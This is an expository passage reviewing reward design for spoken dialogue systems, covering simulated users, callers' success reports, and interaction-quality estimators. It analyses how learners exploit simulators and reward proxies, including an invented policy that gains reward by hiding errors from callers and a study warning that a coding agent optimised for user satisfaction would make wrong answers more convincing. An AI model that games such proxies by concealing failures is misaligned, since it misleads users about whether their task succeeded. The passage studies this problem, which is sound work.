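In terms of S = g(q, u), the reward in these simulations depends only on the service, q, and not on how a caller would judge it. The simulated user gives no rating and has no expectations or standards, so a policy can't gain by lowering them. If the error model garbles every utterance at the same rate, a policy also can't gain by teaching callers to speak more clearly.

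In the 2007 simulator, the simulated user's goal can change during a dialogue. If the system asks about price, the user may add a price condition, and if it reports that nothing matches, the user may drop a condition, for instance by accepting any drink. If success meant meeting the revised goal, a policy could earn reward by getting users to drop conditions that were hard to meet. Su and colleagues counted a dialogue as successful only if it completed the goals generated at the start, which removes that incentive.

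Earlier simulators were simpler. In *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) found that the models with an explicit goal all kept it fixed throughout the dialogue, an assumption they called simplistic. They pointed out that a caller booking a flight may want a window seat but drop the idea on finding that an aisle seat is much cheaper. They also wrote that a simulated user should show a consistent level of expertise, cooperativeness and patience, and that existing techniques covered such individual traits poorly.

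A few researchers modelled some of what was missing. Pietquin's simulator, as the survey describes it, tracked how often the user had mentioned each piece of information and had a variable for whether the user hangs up, a crude form of patience. Pietquin suggested modelling satisfaction in further work. English and Heeman (2005) went furthest on learning. According to Frampton and Lemon, they used reinforcement learning to train the simulated user's strategy and the system's strategy at the same time. Their simulated user changed in response to the system, but in whatever way raised its reward, and Frampton and Lemon question how accurately it represented people.

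Young and colleagues considered a similar arrangement the most obvious long-term approach. They write that the main obstacle was the lack of a sufficiently detailed reward function for the user. A simulated caller that could be won over or put off would need such a function, since its designer would have to specify what callers care about besides a completed task and a short call.

Policies could still exploit simulated users in other ways. Young and colleagues describe POMDP optimisation as "extremely good at exploiting inconsistent behaviour in a user simulator". A policy can score very well on the simulator that trained it and then do badly in field trials, so they suggest testing it on a different simulator. For example, if a simulated caller never hangs up, the system can ask another question whenever the answer adds more than five percentage points to the chance of success, but a real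 caller might have hung up by then.

Language models can now play the user instead. They write whole sentences rather than codes, and a designer can ask for an impatient or inexperienced caller in a line of instructions, without adding variables to a model. But a fluent simulated user may still be more patient than real callers, or better at explaining what it wants, and a policy trained on it could exploit those habits just as earlier policies exploited gaps in an agenda. Neither *AURA* nor *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, both described earlier, took its judgements of quality from the simulated users.

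### Policies learned from people

GP-SARSA made it possible to train a policy without a simulator. In a 2011 experiment by Gašić and colleagues, 252 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, made 2,960 calls over 24 days. Each call had an assigned task, such as finding a Cambridge pub that allowed children and had a television. The HIS system started with a random policy and updated it after every call.

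At the end of the call, callers pressed 1 if they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had completed the task, and 0 if not. The reward was still 20 for success minus the number of turns, but success now meant that the caller had pressed 1. These policies therefore learned from users' opinions, but only from one yes-or-no answer that did not separate satisfaction from perceived success.

Early calls went badly. When one caller asked whether a pub allowed children, the system gave the pub's phone number, and at the end of the call it confirmed a request for a French restaurant. Within a week it handled a similar task smoothly. After 680 calls, its success rate, as reported by callers, did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained on the simulator. Callers reported success in 85.7 per cent of 466 calls to the simulator-trained policy, compared with 36.3 per cent of 114 calls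 to a random one.

Those 680 calls are less than 1 per cent of the usual 100,000 dialogues. Much of the reduction came from the method, but the problem was also small, with four summary features and eleven types of action. Some of the improvement may have come from callers getting used to the system, since they made nearly 12 calls each on average over the whole experiment.

With further training, reported success rose and fell in cycles of about 1,500 calls. Halfway through the experiment, callers' reports began to diverge from the logs.

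For the 2013 experiment, Gašić and colleagues switched to BUDS, with 129 summary features and 16 types of action, and to a guide covering about 150 restaurants. They trained only on calls in which the caller's report matched the log, which left 1,081 of the first 1,274. They then ran the same test on a policy trained on 1,000 calls from people and two policies trained on the simulator.

| Trained on | Training dialogues | Test calls | Callers reporting success | Average reward |
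|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 10,000 | 400 | 93.5% | 12.5 |
| Simulator | 100,000 | 397 | 91.2% | 11.6 |
| People | 1,000 | 410 | 96.8% | 13.4 |

The policy trained on people did significantly better than either of the others. The reward is 20 times the success rate minus the average number of turns, so the table implies that calls averaged about 6.0 turns with this policy and 6.2 with the better of the two trained on the simulator. Roughly three quarters of its advantage in reward over that policy therefore came from more reported successes, and the rest from shorter calls. Ten times as much training on the simulator seems to have made the policy slightly worse with people. Gašić and colleagues suspect overfitting to the simulator, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

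Live training of this kind still depended on paid callers with assigned tasks. Real callers have their own goals, which the system normally doesn't know, so it can't check their reports of success. Su and colleagues later trained models to estimate success from the dialogue.

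## When users think the task succeeded and it did not

A caller's account of a call can differ from the log. Objective task success is whether the dialogue met the goal set in advance, and perceived task success is whether the caller says it did. Suppose a caller to the invented train line wants to go from York to Leeds on Sunday.

| Goal met | Caller reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Success | The system reads out the Sunday trains and the caller writes one down |
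| Yes | Failure | The system asks for the city four times before it reads out the right trains, and the annoyed caller says the call failed |
| No | Failure | The system reads out trains to Luton, and the caller notices |
| No | Success | The recogniser takes "Sunday" for "Monday", the system says "Your train leaves at 9.15", and the caller writes it down |

The last case is an unrecognised failure. Callers can catch an error only if the system reveals it and they know the right answer. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, give the example of a caller who wants to leave from Torino and hears the system ask about Trento. That caller can object, because people know where they are leaving from. But they don't know when the train leaves, which is why they called. Callers' reports of success are therefore least reliable about the information they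 called to get. The caller with the Monday time will discover the error at the station, after rating the call.

Some of these apparent failures happen because the caller makes a mistake. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes a paid caller who was told to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The caller never asked for the address, so the call counted as a failure against the assigned task, even though the system gave the caller everything they asked for.

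### Walker's footnote

ELVIS's callers reported whether they had completed the task and wrote down what they had learned, such as the time and place of a meeting. Walker could have scored those answers against a key but used the callers' own yes or no, noting in a footnote that it had predicted satisfaction better in "some of our earlier results".

The footnote gives no figures and cites no paper. Its source may be *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, an earlier ELVIS trial that collected both kinds of answer. It could also be the paper with the Torino example, which fitted performance functions to ELVIS and to TOOT, a train timetable system. Williams and Young later found the same pattern in their study of tourists.

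This is to be expected, because callers can't be annoyed by an error they don't know about, and they answered both sets of questions on the same form. One of the satisfaction questions also asked whether the message had been easy to find. Perceived success is a sensible predictor of satisfaction, but that doesn't make it a good reward, because a learner rewarded for it gains as much when a caller wrongly believes the task succeeded as when the caller is right.

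The risk of callers mistaking failure for success was probably modest in ELVIS, because they heard the messages themselves and could tell whether one was from Kim. The risk was greater when the task asked for any scheduled meetings, because a caller who had found one couldn't be sure there wasn't another. Walker reports that perceived completion rose with the learned policy, but gives no objective completion rate for comparison.

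### More reported successes, similar ratings

In *Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*, Lemon, Georgila and Henderson also relied on callers' reports. Their 2006 trial used TownInfo, a tourist guide that spoke its results and marked them on a map. The learned policy came from the Communicator flight-booking dialogues. To reuse it, they matched each flight slot to a tourist slot, so the policy's question about the destination city became a question about the type of food.

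Eighteen people did ten tasks each, five with the learned policy and five with a hand-written one.

| | Hand-written policy | Learned policy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived completion | 67.6% | 81.8% | < .03 |
| System turns per dialogue | 14.9 | 11.6 | < .01 |
| User preference (1 to 5) | 2.75 | 2.67 | not significant |

User preference combines three questions: whether the information was easy to get, whether the system worked as expected, and whether the person would use it regularly. The flat ratings don't show that users were indifferent to success, because the expected effect is small. With ELVIS's weight of 0.27, satisfaction is predicted to rise by only about 0.09 standard deviations when perceived completion rises by 14 points, and a difference that small would probably go undetected in 180 dialogues.

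It is harder to say whether objective success rose. Users wrote down the name of the place the system had offered and said whether it matched their search. Because the tasks were assigned, Lemon and colleagues could have checked the names against the database, but they report only the users' answers. The learned policy confirmed less often than the hand-written one, which gave users fewer chances to notice a recognition error. Some of the extra successes may therefore have been failures that users did not notice.

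Other differences suggest a real improvement. The hand-written policy kept returning to any slot that was still empty, which caused trouble for people the recogniser understood badly, whereas the learned policy could move on. Skipping a question was fairly safe in this trial because the database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so at worst the system presented all six of one kind.

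### Checking reports against the answer key

In their 2011 experiment with paid callers, Gašić and colleagues measured both kinds of success. A call counted as complete only if the system had provided everything in the assigned task, including details such as the postcode. Their percentages imply these outcomes per 100 calls, rounded.

| | Random policy | Policy learning from callers | Policy trained on the simulator |
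|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, caller reports success | 14 | 51 | 60 |
| Complete, caller reports failure | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Incomplete, caller reports failure | 61 | 20 | 12 |
| Incomplete, caller reports success | 21 | 26 | 25 |
| Share of incomplete calls reported as successes | 26% | 57% | 68% |

The better policies completed far more tasks, but unrecognised failures did not become rarer, because almost all the failures that disappeared were ones callers would have noticed. Callers' reports of success were still more reliable with a better policy, because more calls had succeeded. The task was incomplete in about 60 per cent of reported successes with the random policy, compared with about 29 per cent with the policy trained on the simulator.

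Gašić and colleagues explain that callers easily spot a failure when the system behaves irrationally, but find it harder when the system makes sense, and then tend to report success. Training probably changed the kind of failure too. A random policy may offer the wrong pub or none at all, while a trained one may find the right pub but leave out the postcode, which a caller could reasonably count as a success.

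False reports can badly damage learning. When Gašić and colleagues gave a learner the wrong reward in 30 per cent of simulated dialogues, its performance fell much further than when up to half of the user's input was wrong. Real callers' reports were wrong about as often. In 1,952 of the recorded calls, they agreed with the key 1,362 times, or 70 per cent. A policy trained only on those 1,362 calls did better with simulated users than one trained on all 1,952.

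This filter became the group's standard remedy. In the 2013 experiment by Gašić and colleagues, it removed 15 per cent of the calls, and learning no longer went through the long cycles seen in 2011. *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (2016) still used it.

The filter wastes data. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, needed about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones. The filter also needs a known correct answer to check against, which exists only when researchers assign the task. Walker and colleagues had already noted that outside a controlled experiment, deciding whether users accomplished their task typically requires a subjective judgement.

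Real callers' feedback is also less dependable in other ways. According to Su and colleagues (2018), many hang up once they have what they need, and some say yes out of politeness. Paid callers may misreport for different reasons, such as forgetting part of the task or worrying that their answer will affect their pay.

### Estimating success without an answer key

In 2015, Su and colleagues replaced the caller's report of whether the task had succeeded with a neural network's estimate. After every turn, the network received 617 numbers describing what the user had probably said, the system's belief state, its last action and the length of the call so far. At the end, the network classified the call as a success or a failure, and the group used this result in its usual reward.

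The training examples came from simulated users, whose goals the researchers knew. A simulated user states all its requirements, so success in simulation means the system supplied everything the user asked for. Su and colleagues expected a network trained on these examples to recognise the same kind of success in calls from people whose goals were unknown. After training on 18,000 dialogues, the network classified over 93 per cent of simulated test dialogues correctly.

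They then trained three policies on the network's estimates and three on filtered reports, with 500 usable calls each. In 600 further calls, callers reported success 89.5 per cent of the time with the policies trained on the network's estimates and 84.9 per cent with the others. The gap could be due to chance, but the network matched the filter without using an answer key or discarding any calls.

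However, the network's input is what the system believes the caller said, not the caller's actual words. If the recogniser confidently recognises "Sunday" as "Monday" and the caller doesn't object, the call looks just like a successful request for Monday trains. Simulated failures also differed from real ones. Most ran to the 30-turn limit, whereas real callers gave up at any point.

The 2016 method learned from real callers instead. First, one network was trained to compress each call into 64 numbers, called a dialogue embedding, and a second was trained to reconstruct the call from those numbers, turn by turn. This training used 8,565 recorded calls and needed no ratings. Similar calls tended to get similar embeddings, so a rating of one call could help estimate the success of others.

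A Gaussian process, the method the group already used to estimate the value of actions, then estimated the probability that a call had succeeded. Its kernel was

k(d, d′) = a² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σ²

where d and d′ are the embeddings of two calls. The first term makes nearby calls influence each other's estimates, with l setting how far that influence reaches and a its strength. The second term, σ², allows for random errors in the ratings. If nine callers report success and a tenth reports failure after a very similar call, the model can treat the tenth report as a probable mistake.

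The model's estimated probability of success also determined when users were asked for a rating. At first they were asked after every call. Over the first 50 calls, requests narrowed to calls with an estimate between 0.15 and 0.85. For other calls, the model's prediction served as the reward. Training needed only about 150 ratings in 850 calls.

Su and colleagues compared four sources of reward, training three policies with each.

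| Source of the reward | Reported success, calls 400–500 | Reported success, calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that match the answer key | 85.0% | not tested |
| Network trained on simulated users | 89.0% | not tested |
| All reports | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian process | 91.7% | 90.9% |

The last three did not differ significantly at first, but the Gaussian process was significantly better than raw reports in the later calls. The 2018 paper added a comparison with embeddings trained on labelled simulated calls. These helped slightly early on, but after 300 calls the two kinds of embedding performed similarly.

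All the percentages in the table are based on callers' own reports of success, which can't show which policy met the most goals. The unreliability of such reports had motivated the work. The filtered policies had the lowest reported success, but they might have done better if the calls had been scored against an answer key.

The model also missed many failures that callers did recognise. In the 2,096 calls where it relied on its own prediction, callers reported 204 failures, and it identified only 52 per cent of them. The policy therefore received the full 20 points for about 98 calls that callers considered failures, which is less than 5 per cent of the 2,096.

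A noise term can correct for occasional careless answers but not for errors that most callers make. If nine callers in ten report success after a certain kind of failed call, the model learns to predict success for such calls. Its estimated probability of success then rises above 0.85, and the system stops asking callers whether those calls succeeded.

### A reward for hiding failures

Suppose the train information line can give its answer in two ways. Policy A names the day and the cities before the departure time, so most callers who are given the wrong train notice. Policy B gives only the time. The recogniser makes the same errors under both policies. In this invented example, each call takes six turns, and the reward is 20 for success, minus one per turn.

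| Per 100 calls | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Right trains | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong trains, caller notices | 24 | 3 |
| Wrong trains, caller does not notice | 6 | 27 |
| Average reward if success comes from the answer key | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Average reward if success comes from callers' reports | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| Average reward if training keeps only matching calls | 8.9 | 13.2 |

The two policies score equally against the answer key, but B scores 4.2 points higher on callers' reports because it turns 21 recognised failures in every 100 calls into unrecognised ones (20 × 0.21 = 4.2). If B gave every caller the wrong trains and only one in ten noticed, 90 in 100 would still report success. The average reward would be 12, and a learner trained on these reports would choose B.

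The Cambridge filter helps little here. It discards unrecognised failures, so they neither raise nor lower the reward. It keeps 94 of A's calls and 73 of B's, and 70 of each succeeded, so B appears to succeed 96 per cent of the time. If one in ten of the callers B fails still noticed, the share of B's callers who hear the right trains would have to fall from 70 to 22 in 100 before A scored higher on the filtered reward.

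The filter works well when disagreements have little to do with the policy, as when paid callers forget to ask for a postcode. It fails when the policy affects whether callers notice errors. If there is an answer key, the simple solution is to use it alone as the reward, but the system then loses points whenever a caller forgets part of the task.

The 2011 results don't show a learner exploiting callers in this way. Callers missed 57 per cent of failures with the policy that learned from their reports, and 68 per cent with the policy that was trained on the simulator and never received reports from people. Users can therefore miss many failures even when the policy was not rewarded for hiding them.

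Gašić and colleagues suggested looking for other signs of success, such as whether the user later makes a reservation. That would catch some failures, but a caller who believes a wrong departure time may well still buy a ticket.

### Programmers and a coding agent in 2026

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues found a similar gap in their study of GitHub Copilot's command-line assistant, a current AI agent. Programmers agreed with 91 to 94 per cent of its answers about whether a health records system met legal requirements, but those answers poorly matched the ones two experts had worked out independently and then reconciled. The assistant scored only 0.20 for finding the relevant code, and even that may be too high, since the reported precision and recall (0.151 and 0.142) would give about 0.15.

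Unlike the caller with the wrong train time, these programmers had the code and could have checked the answers. Checking would have meant tracing a requirement through an unfamiliar program, which is much of the work they were using the assistant to avoid. Strict scoring may also explain some of the gap. The experts chose among four levels, from "satisfied" to "denied", so an answer of "weakly satisfied" counted as wrong if they had chosen "satisfied", although a programmer might reasonably accept it.

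Because of this gap, Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also warn against optimising an agent for their satisfaction formula. They expect its wrong answers to become more convincing rather than rarer, which would widen the gap. They did not test this prediction by training an agent on the formula.

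## Interaction-quality estimators as the reward

While Su and colleagues trained models to estimate whether a task had succeeded, researchers at Ulm University in Germany built models to estimate how well the conversation itself was going. They called this interaction quality, which expert annotators score from 1 to 5 for the dialogue up to a given turn. A model trained on these scores can rate a new call without asking the caller anything or knowing what the caller wanted. In 2017, such a model's ratings served as the reward for dialogue policies that found restaurants, hotels and laptops.

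### Why experts replaced users

PARADISE scores a whole call after it ends. Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, wanted a score at every point during the call, so that a system could change its strategy or transfer the caller to a human operator if the call was going badly. They considered it practically impossible to get such scores from real callers. Laboratory volunteers could stop to rate every exchange, but their tasks would be invented.

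Schmitt and colleagues also thought that users' ratings varied too much to support a general model. People differ in how strictly they judge, and their ratings reflect things like the synthetic voice or their opinion of such systems in general. The experts, three advanced students of computer science and engineering, were expected to ignore all this and judge only how the dialogue went. Schmitt and colleagues accepted that only users can determine their own satisfaction, so they gave the experts' score a different name.

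### The LEGO calls and the scoring rules

The students scored calls to Let's Go, a service that gave bus times to the public in Pittsburgh. The resulting collection, LEGO, contains 200 calls from 2006 with 4,885 exchanges, each normally a system turn followed by the caller's reply. Schmitt, Ultes and Minker (2012), in *A Parameterized and Annotated Spoken Dialog Corpus of the CMU Let's Go*, offered it as a standard basis for comparing methods.

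In one low-scoring call, the caller asked about the 28X bus to the airport, and the system replied, "The 56C. Is this correct?" It twice asked the caller for shorter answers because it had trouble with long sentences. After about thirty prompts, it reported that the start and the destination were both the airport. The caller eventually hung up.

The students had sixteen rules for scoring such calls. The first was to mirror the user's point of view as objectively as possible. Most of the others limited how the score could change.

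| Situation | Score |
|---|---|
| Start of the call, up to the first user input | 5 |
| Ordinary exchange | Rises or falls by one point at most |
| Hot anger or sudden frustration | Can fall by two points |
| The dialogue collapses, for example when a frustrated caller hangs up | Can go straight to 1 |
| The caller adapts to the system and this works | Can rise by two points |
| The system says that a request is out of scope | Need not fall, since the task can count as completed |
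| A consistently poor call ends with a reasonable result | Can rise |

Even with these rules, all three students gave different scores to 21 per cent of the exchanges. Their agreement on exact scores, corrected for chance, was only 0.31. They agreed much more on which exchanges were better or worse, with an average rank correlation of 0.72. Some of that agreement comes from the rules, because every call starts at 5 and the score usually moves in small steps. Schmitt and colleagues used the median of the three scores as the final score.

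### Experts' scores and users' ratings

Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, compared callers' satisfaction ratings with experts' scores on 128 calls that 38 people had made to Let's Go in a laboratory. The callers rated each of the 2,897 exchanges as it ended, and the experts scored them later. The rank correlation was 0.66. Both ratings started at 5 in every call, so part of the correlation probably comes from both falling as calls went wrong.

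Next, the researchers trained programs on the experts' scores and tested them on the users' ratings. They measured accuracy by average recall, which is the share of exchanges at each of the five scores that the program gets right, averaged over the five scores. Guessing gives 0.20. The best method reached 0.50 when trained on users' ratings, but 0.34 when trained on experts' scores. It put exchanges in roughly the right order either way (rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.59), so the experts' scores were more useful for predicting which exchanges users would rate higher than for predicting the exact ratings.

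Ultes and colleagues nevertheless recommended expert scores for most purposes. They argued that the two kinds of rating are similar enough, that expert scores are cheaper, and that programs predict them more accurately. The first two reasons are reasonable grounds for using expert scores to find a system's weak points. The third has little bearing on whether they make a good reward, because a score can be easy to predict and still leave out things that callers care about.

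The relationship was much weaker in a later study at Amazon. Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019), in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, asked eight people to carry out tasks with the Alexa voice assistant and rate each turn. Three annotators scored 700 of the turns for interaction quality. Their scores correlated at only 0.20 with one another on average, and at 0.32 with the users' ratings. Alexa users can move from music to their calendar in one conversation, and under the rules annotators had to score each unrelated request separately. They often disagreed about where a new request began.

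Bodigutla and colleagues proposed scoring each response by itself instead. On their scale, 1 means the system failed to understand and fulfil the request, and 5 means it satisfied the request completely and efficiently. Annotators could also see what the user said next, such as a complaint or a rephrased request. These scores correlated at 0.76 with users' ratings. The comparison isn't exact, because users rated single responses in one half of the study and the conversation so far in the other. But annotators using the new scale also judge directly whether the system did what the user wanted, which under the Ulm rules mostly depends on the annotator's general impression.

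### What the estimator receives

The first program to estimate interaction quality was a support vector machine (SVM), which learns boundaries between groups of examples. Schmitt and colleagues gave it up to 52 measurements for each exchange. The most informative was the number of rejections so far, and most of the other top measurements also concerned speech recognition or repeated prompts. Adding a human annotator's labels for the caller's anger barely improved the estimates.

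They also tried a linear regression like the one in PARADISE. It gave a weight of 0.78 to the number of system turns and −0.72 to the number of user turns, although the two counts are nearly the same. The number of successful recognitions had a weight of −0.74, which implies that interactions got worse as the system understood more. Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the relationship was not linear. Strong correlations between the predictors, the problem Hajdinjak and Mihelič found in PARADISE, would also produce such weights. The SVM was much more accurate, but it has no simple list of weights that a designer could check for odd values.

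The version that later supplied the reward used 16 inputs:

| Covers | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Current exchange | Whether recognition succeeded; the recogniser's confidence; whether the system repeated its question; whether it made a statement or asked a question; whether it asked for confirmation |
| Last three exchanges | Average confidence; numbers of successful recognitions, rejections, repeated questions and system questions |
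| Whole call so far | Average confidence; number of exchanges; number and share of successful recognitions; number and share of rejections |

None of these inputs contains the caller's goal, the caller's words or the information the system gave, so the same estimator can score calls about buses, hotels or laptops. But if the recogniser transcribes "Sunday" as "Monday" with high confidence, the estimator counts the exchange as a successful recognition.

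### Accuracy on new calls

An ordinary SVM treats the five scores as unrelated categories, so mistaking a 1 for a 5 is no worse than mistaking it for a 2. El Asri, Khouzaimi and colleagues (2014), in *Ordinal Regression for Interaction Quality Prediction*, used a version that takes the order of the scores into account. It calculates one number for each exchange and learns four thresholds that divide the number line into five ranges, one for each score. If the thresholds were −1.5, −0.5, 0.4 and 1.3, for example, an exchange at 0.9 would get a 4.

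On the LEGO calls, this reduced the average error from 0.58 points to 0.45 and raised the rank correlation with the experts' scores from 0.78 to 0.84. El Asri and colleagues considered the rank correlation especially important for reinforcement learning, because a reward should rank a system's actions as the experts would.

*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs and the Impact on Dialogue* (Ultes, 2020) replaced the SVM with a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a neural network that reads the exchanges up to the current one both forwards and backwards. An attention mechanism gives some exchanges more weight than others. The network needs only the five inputs that describe single exchanges, because it can learn how earlier exchanges matter.

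The BiLSTM reached an average recall of 0.75 when Ultes divided the data by exchange, as earlier researchers usually had, but only 0.54 when all the exchanges of a call were kept together in either the training or the test data. With the first split, the network could train on the first ten exchanges of a call and be tested on the first eleven. Those two examples are almost identical, and their scores rarely differ by more than a point, so a network that has memorised the first can often get the second right.

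| Estimator | Average recall, exchanges divided at random | Average recall, whole calls held out | Within one point, whole calls held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM with 16 inputs | 0.55 | 0.44 | 86% |
| Ordinal regression | 0.55 | not tested | not tested |
| BiLSTM with attention | 0.75 | 0.54 | 94% |

Human annotators reach 0.69, but this figure is inflated because it compares each annotator with the median of three scores, including the annotator's own.

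Ultes argues that an error of one point has little effect on a reward. That is reasonable for random errors, but a learner can exploit errors that depend on the system's behaviour.

Changes to the system may also make the estimates less accurate. *Analysis of an Extended Interaction Quality Corpus* (Ultes, Platero Sánchez and colleagues, 2015) added 201 calls from 2007, after Let's Go had been updated. The average score rose from 3.39 to 4.46. An SVM trained on the 2006 calls had an average recall of only 0.33 on the 2007 calls, and one trained on the 2007 calls had 0.39 on the 2006 calls. Both sets of calls were to the same bus service, one year apart, whereas the 2017 experiments trained an estimator on bus calls and applied it to dialogues about hotels and laptops.

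### From a score to a reward

El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012) had already used experts' scores to derive a reward. In *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, experts scored whole dialogues for the quality of their management, and an algorithm spread each score over the states the dialogue had passed through. A learner could then receive rewards during a call instead of only at the end. The same researchers' later paper, *Task Completion Transfer Learning for Reward Inference*, inferred the reward from users' scores. This was difficult partly because task completion influences those scores, but a system can't calculate it during a call.

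The Ulm estimator scores every exchange, but the reward uses only the last score. In 2017 Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, defined it as

R = −T + 5(iq − 1)

where T is the number of turns and iq is the estimated quality at the end of the dialogue. A score of 5 earns 20 points before the deduction for length, the same as success in the usual reward, and a score of 1 earns nothing. Each point of quality is worth five turns. An extra question therefore pays off if it raises the expected final score by more than 0.2. The estimator also counts exchanges, so a long call can lose points twice.

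Two of their example dialogues show how far the rewards can differ. Both are successful dialogues with a Cambridge restaurant guide during training with people. In the first, where the policy was learning from success, the system gave its greeting twice and asked about the price range three times. In the second, where the policy was learning from estimated quality, the system confirmed the type of food twice but otherwise did not repeat itself.

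| | First dialogue | Second dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 7 | 6 |
| Estimated quality | 1 | 4 |
| Success reward | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| Quality reward | 5 × 0 − 7 = −7 | 5 × 3 − 6 = 9 |

The dialogues differ by one point under the success reward and by 16 under the quality reward. Most callers would surely prefer the second dialogue, so here the quality reward better reflects their preference.

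A wrong answer can reverse the advantage. Suppose the invented train line's system mishears "Sunday" as "Monday" with high confidence and reads out the wrong trains after four smooth turns. The success reward is −4, but the quality reward is 16 if the estimator gives the call a 5.

### Results in simulation

Ultes, Miehle and Minker ran an earlier test with a simulator of Let's Go callers, reported in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*. Each dialogue earned 20 points if its final quality was at least 4, and lost one point per turn. Policies trained on this reward completed 56.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 45.4 per cent for policies trained on success, but the difference was not significant. Estimated quality averaged 2.0 and 1.5 respectively, so both kinds of policy were poor.

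The larger experiment of 2017 covered six domains: restaurants and hotels in Cambridge and San Francisco, laptops, and televisions. Ultes and colleagues trained each policy on 1,000 dialogues with an agenda-based user simulator and tested it on 100 more, three times over. An error model garbled 0, 15 or 30 per cent of what the simulated user said. Each pair of figures below gives the result for the success reward first, then the quality reward. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

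| Guide | Errors | Tasks completed | Estimated quality | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 0% | 98%, 98% | 3.88, 3.96 | 4.37, 4.34 |
| | 15% | 86%, 85% | 3.51, 3.76* | 5.21, 4.93 |
| | 30% | 84%, 76%* | 3.34, 3.46 | 5.73, 5.54 |
| Cambridge hotels | 0% | 97%, 96% | 3.02, 3.32* | 5.74, 5.79 |
| | 15% | 79%, 66%* | 2.69, 3.21* | 7.27, 6.53* |
| | 30% | 62%, 55% | 2.13, 2.72* | 8.81, 7.87* |
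| San Francisco restaurants | 0% | 93%, 93% | 2.88, 3.36* | 6.31, 5.57* |
| | 15% | 58%, 65% | 2.50, 3.25* | 8.03, 6.62* |
| | 30% | 46%, 41% | 2.17, 2.71* | 9.13, 7.95* |
| San Francisco hotels | 0% | 94%, 93% | 3.10, 3.36* | 5.66, 5.92 |
| | 15% | 71%, 67% | 2.61, 3.07* | 7.00, 6.73 |
| | 30% | 51%, 50% | 2.29, 2.77* | 8.94, 8.64 |
| Laptops | 0% | 85%, 89% | 2.68, 3.11* | 7.01, 6.15* |
| | 15% | 59%, 63% | 2.12, 2.97* | 9.04, 6.72* |
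| | 30% | 45%, 41% | 2.10, 2.52* | 9.11, 8.09* |
| Televisions | 0% | 92%, 86%* | 3.08, 3.42* | 5.84, 5.76 |
| | 15% | 85%, 78%* | 2.85, 3.44* | 6.78, 5.88* |
| | 30% | 69%, 68% | 2.77, 3.06* | 7.20, 6.75 |

Estimated quality was higher with the quality reward in all 18 comparisons. But the same estimator produced both the reward and the scores, so the increase shows that the learner raised its reward and is little evidence that people would have liked the dialogues better. Ultes and colleagues report no expert scores for these dialogues to check the estimates against.

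Task success does not depend on the estimator, and the estimator-based reward did worse on it. The average loss was about one percentage point without errors, two at a 15 per cent error rate and four at 30 per cent. All four significant differences favoured the success reward. The estimator-based reward has no information about the task, yet policies trained with it still completed most of the tasks that the others did.

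Cambridge hotels at 15 per cent errors had the largest loss. The average rewards can be worked out from the table:

| | Policy trained on success | Policy trained on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Average success reward | 20 × 0.79 − 7.27 = 8.5 | 20 × 0.66 − 6.53 = 6.7 |
| Average quality reward | 5 × 1.69 − 7.27 = 1.2 | 5 × 2.21 − 6.53 = 4.5 |

Each policy scores higher on its own reward. The second policy scores 3.3 points higher than the first on the quality reward, but 13 more users in every 100 fail to get what they asked for than with the first.

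Ultes and colleagues suggest that the estimator is less suited to guides that differ more from the bus service. They also point out that interaction quality distinguishes success from failure less well in noisy conditions. A successful call with many rejections can score about as low as a failed one. The policy then gains little reward from continuing a noisy dialogue until it reaches the right answer, which would be consistent with the shorter dialogues in the hotel guide.

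Ultes repeated the experiment in 2020 with both the SVM and the BiLSTM, on five of the guides and with different simulation settings. At a 15 per cent error rate, policies trained on success completed 92 per cent of tasks on average, compared with 89 per cent for the SVM reward and 91 per cent for the BiLSTM reward. At a 30 per cent error rate, the figures were 83, 81 and 82 per cent.

In the Cambridge hotel guide at a 15 per cent error rate, success was 96 per cent with the success reward, 89 per cent with the SVM and 93 per cent with the BiLSTM. This time, using either estimator as the reward lowered success without raising even the estimated quality. The BiLSTM did worse than the SVM in the San Francisco restaurant guide at the same error rate, where success was 84 per cent with the BiLSTM, 88 per cent with the SVM and 90 per cent with the success reward.

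The two estimators also scored the same dialogues differently. At a 30 per cent error rate, dialogues from policies trained on success averaged 2.49 with the SVM and 2.78 with the BiLSTM. Training on estimated quality raised the SVM's average by 0.31 and the BiLSTM's by 0.19, so the gains were about as large as the difference between the estimators. Ultes scored each policy trained on estimated quality only with the estimator used to train it. Scoring it with the other estimator would have been a better check.

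### Training with people

In 2017 Ultes and colleagues also trained policies on paid workers' calls to the Cambridge restaurant guide. After each call, the workers said whether they had found everything they wanted and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The researchers trained two policies with each of three rewards: success, estimated quality and the workers' own ratings. For the success reward, they kept only calls in which the worker's report matched the assigned task, as the Cambridge group usually did.

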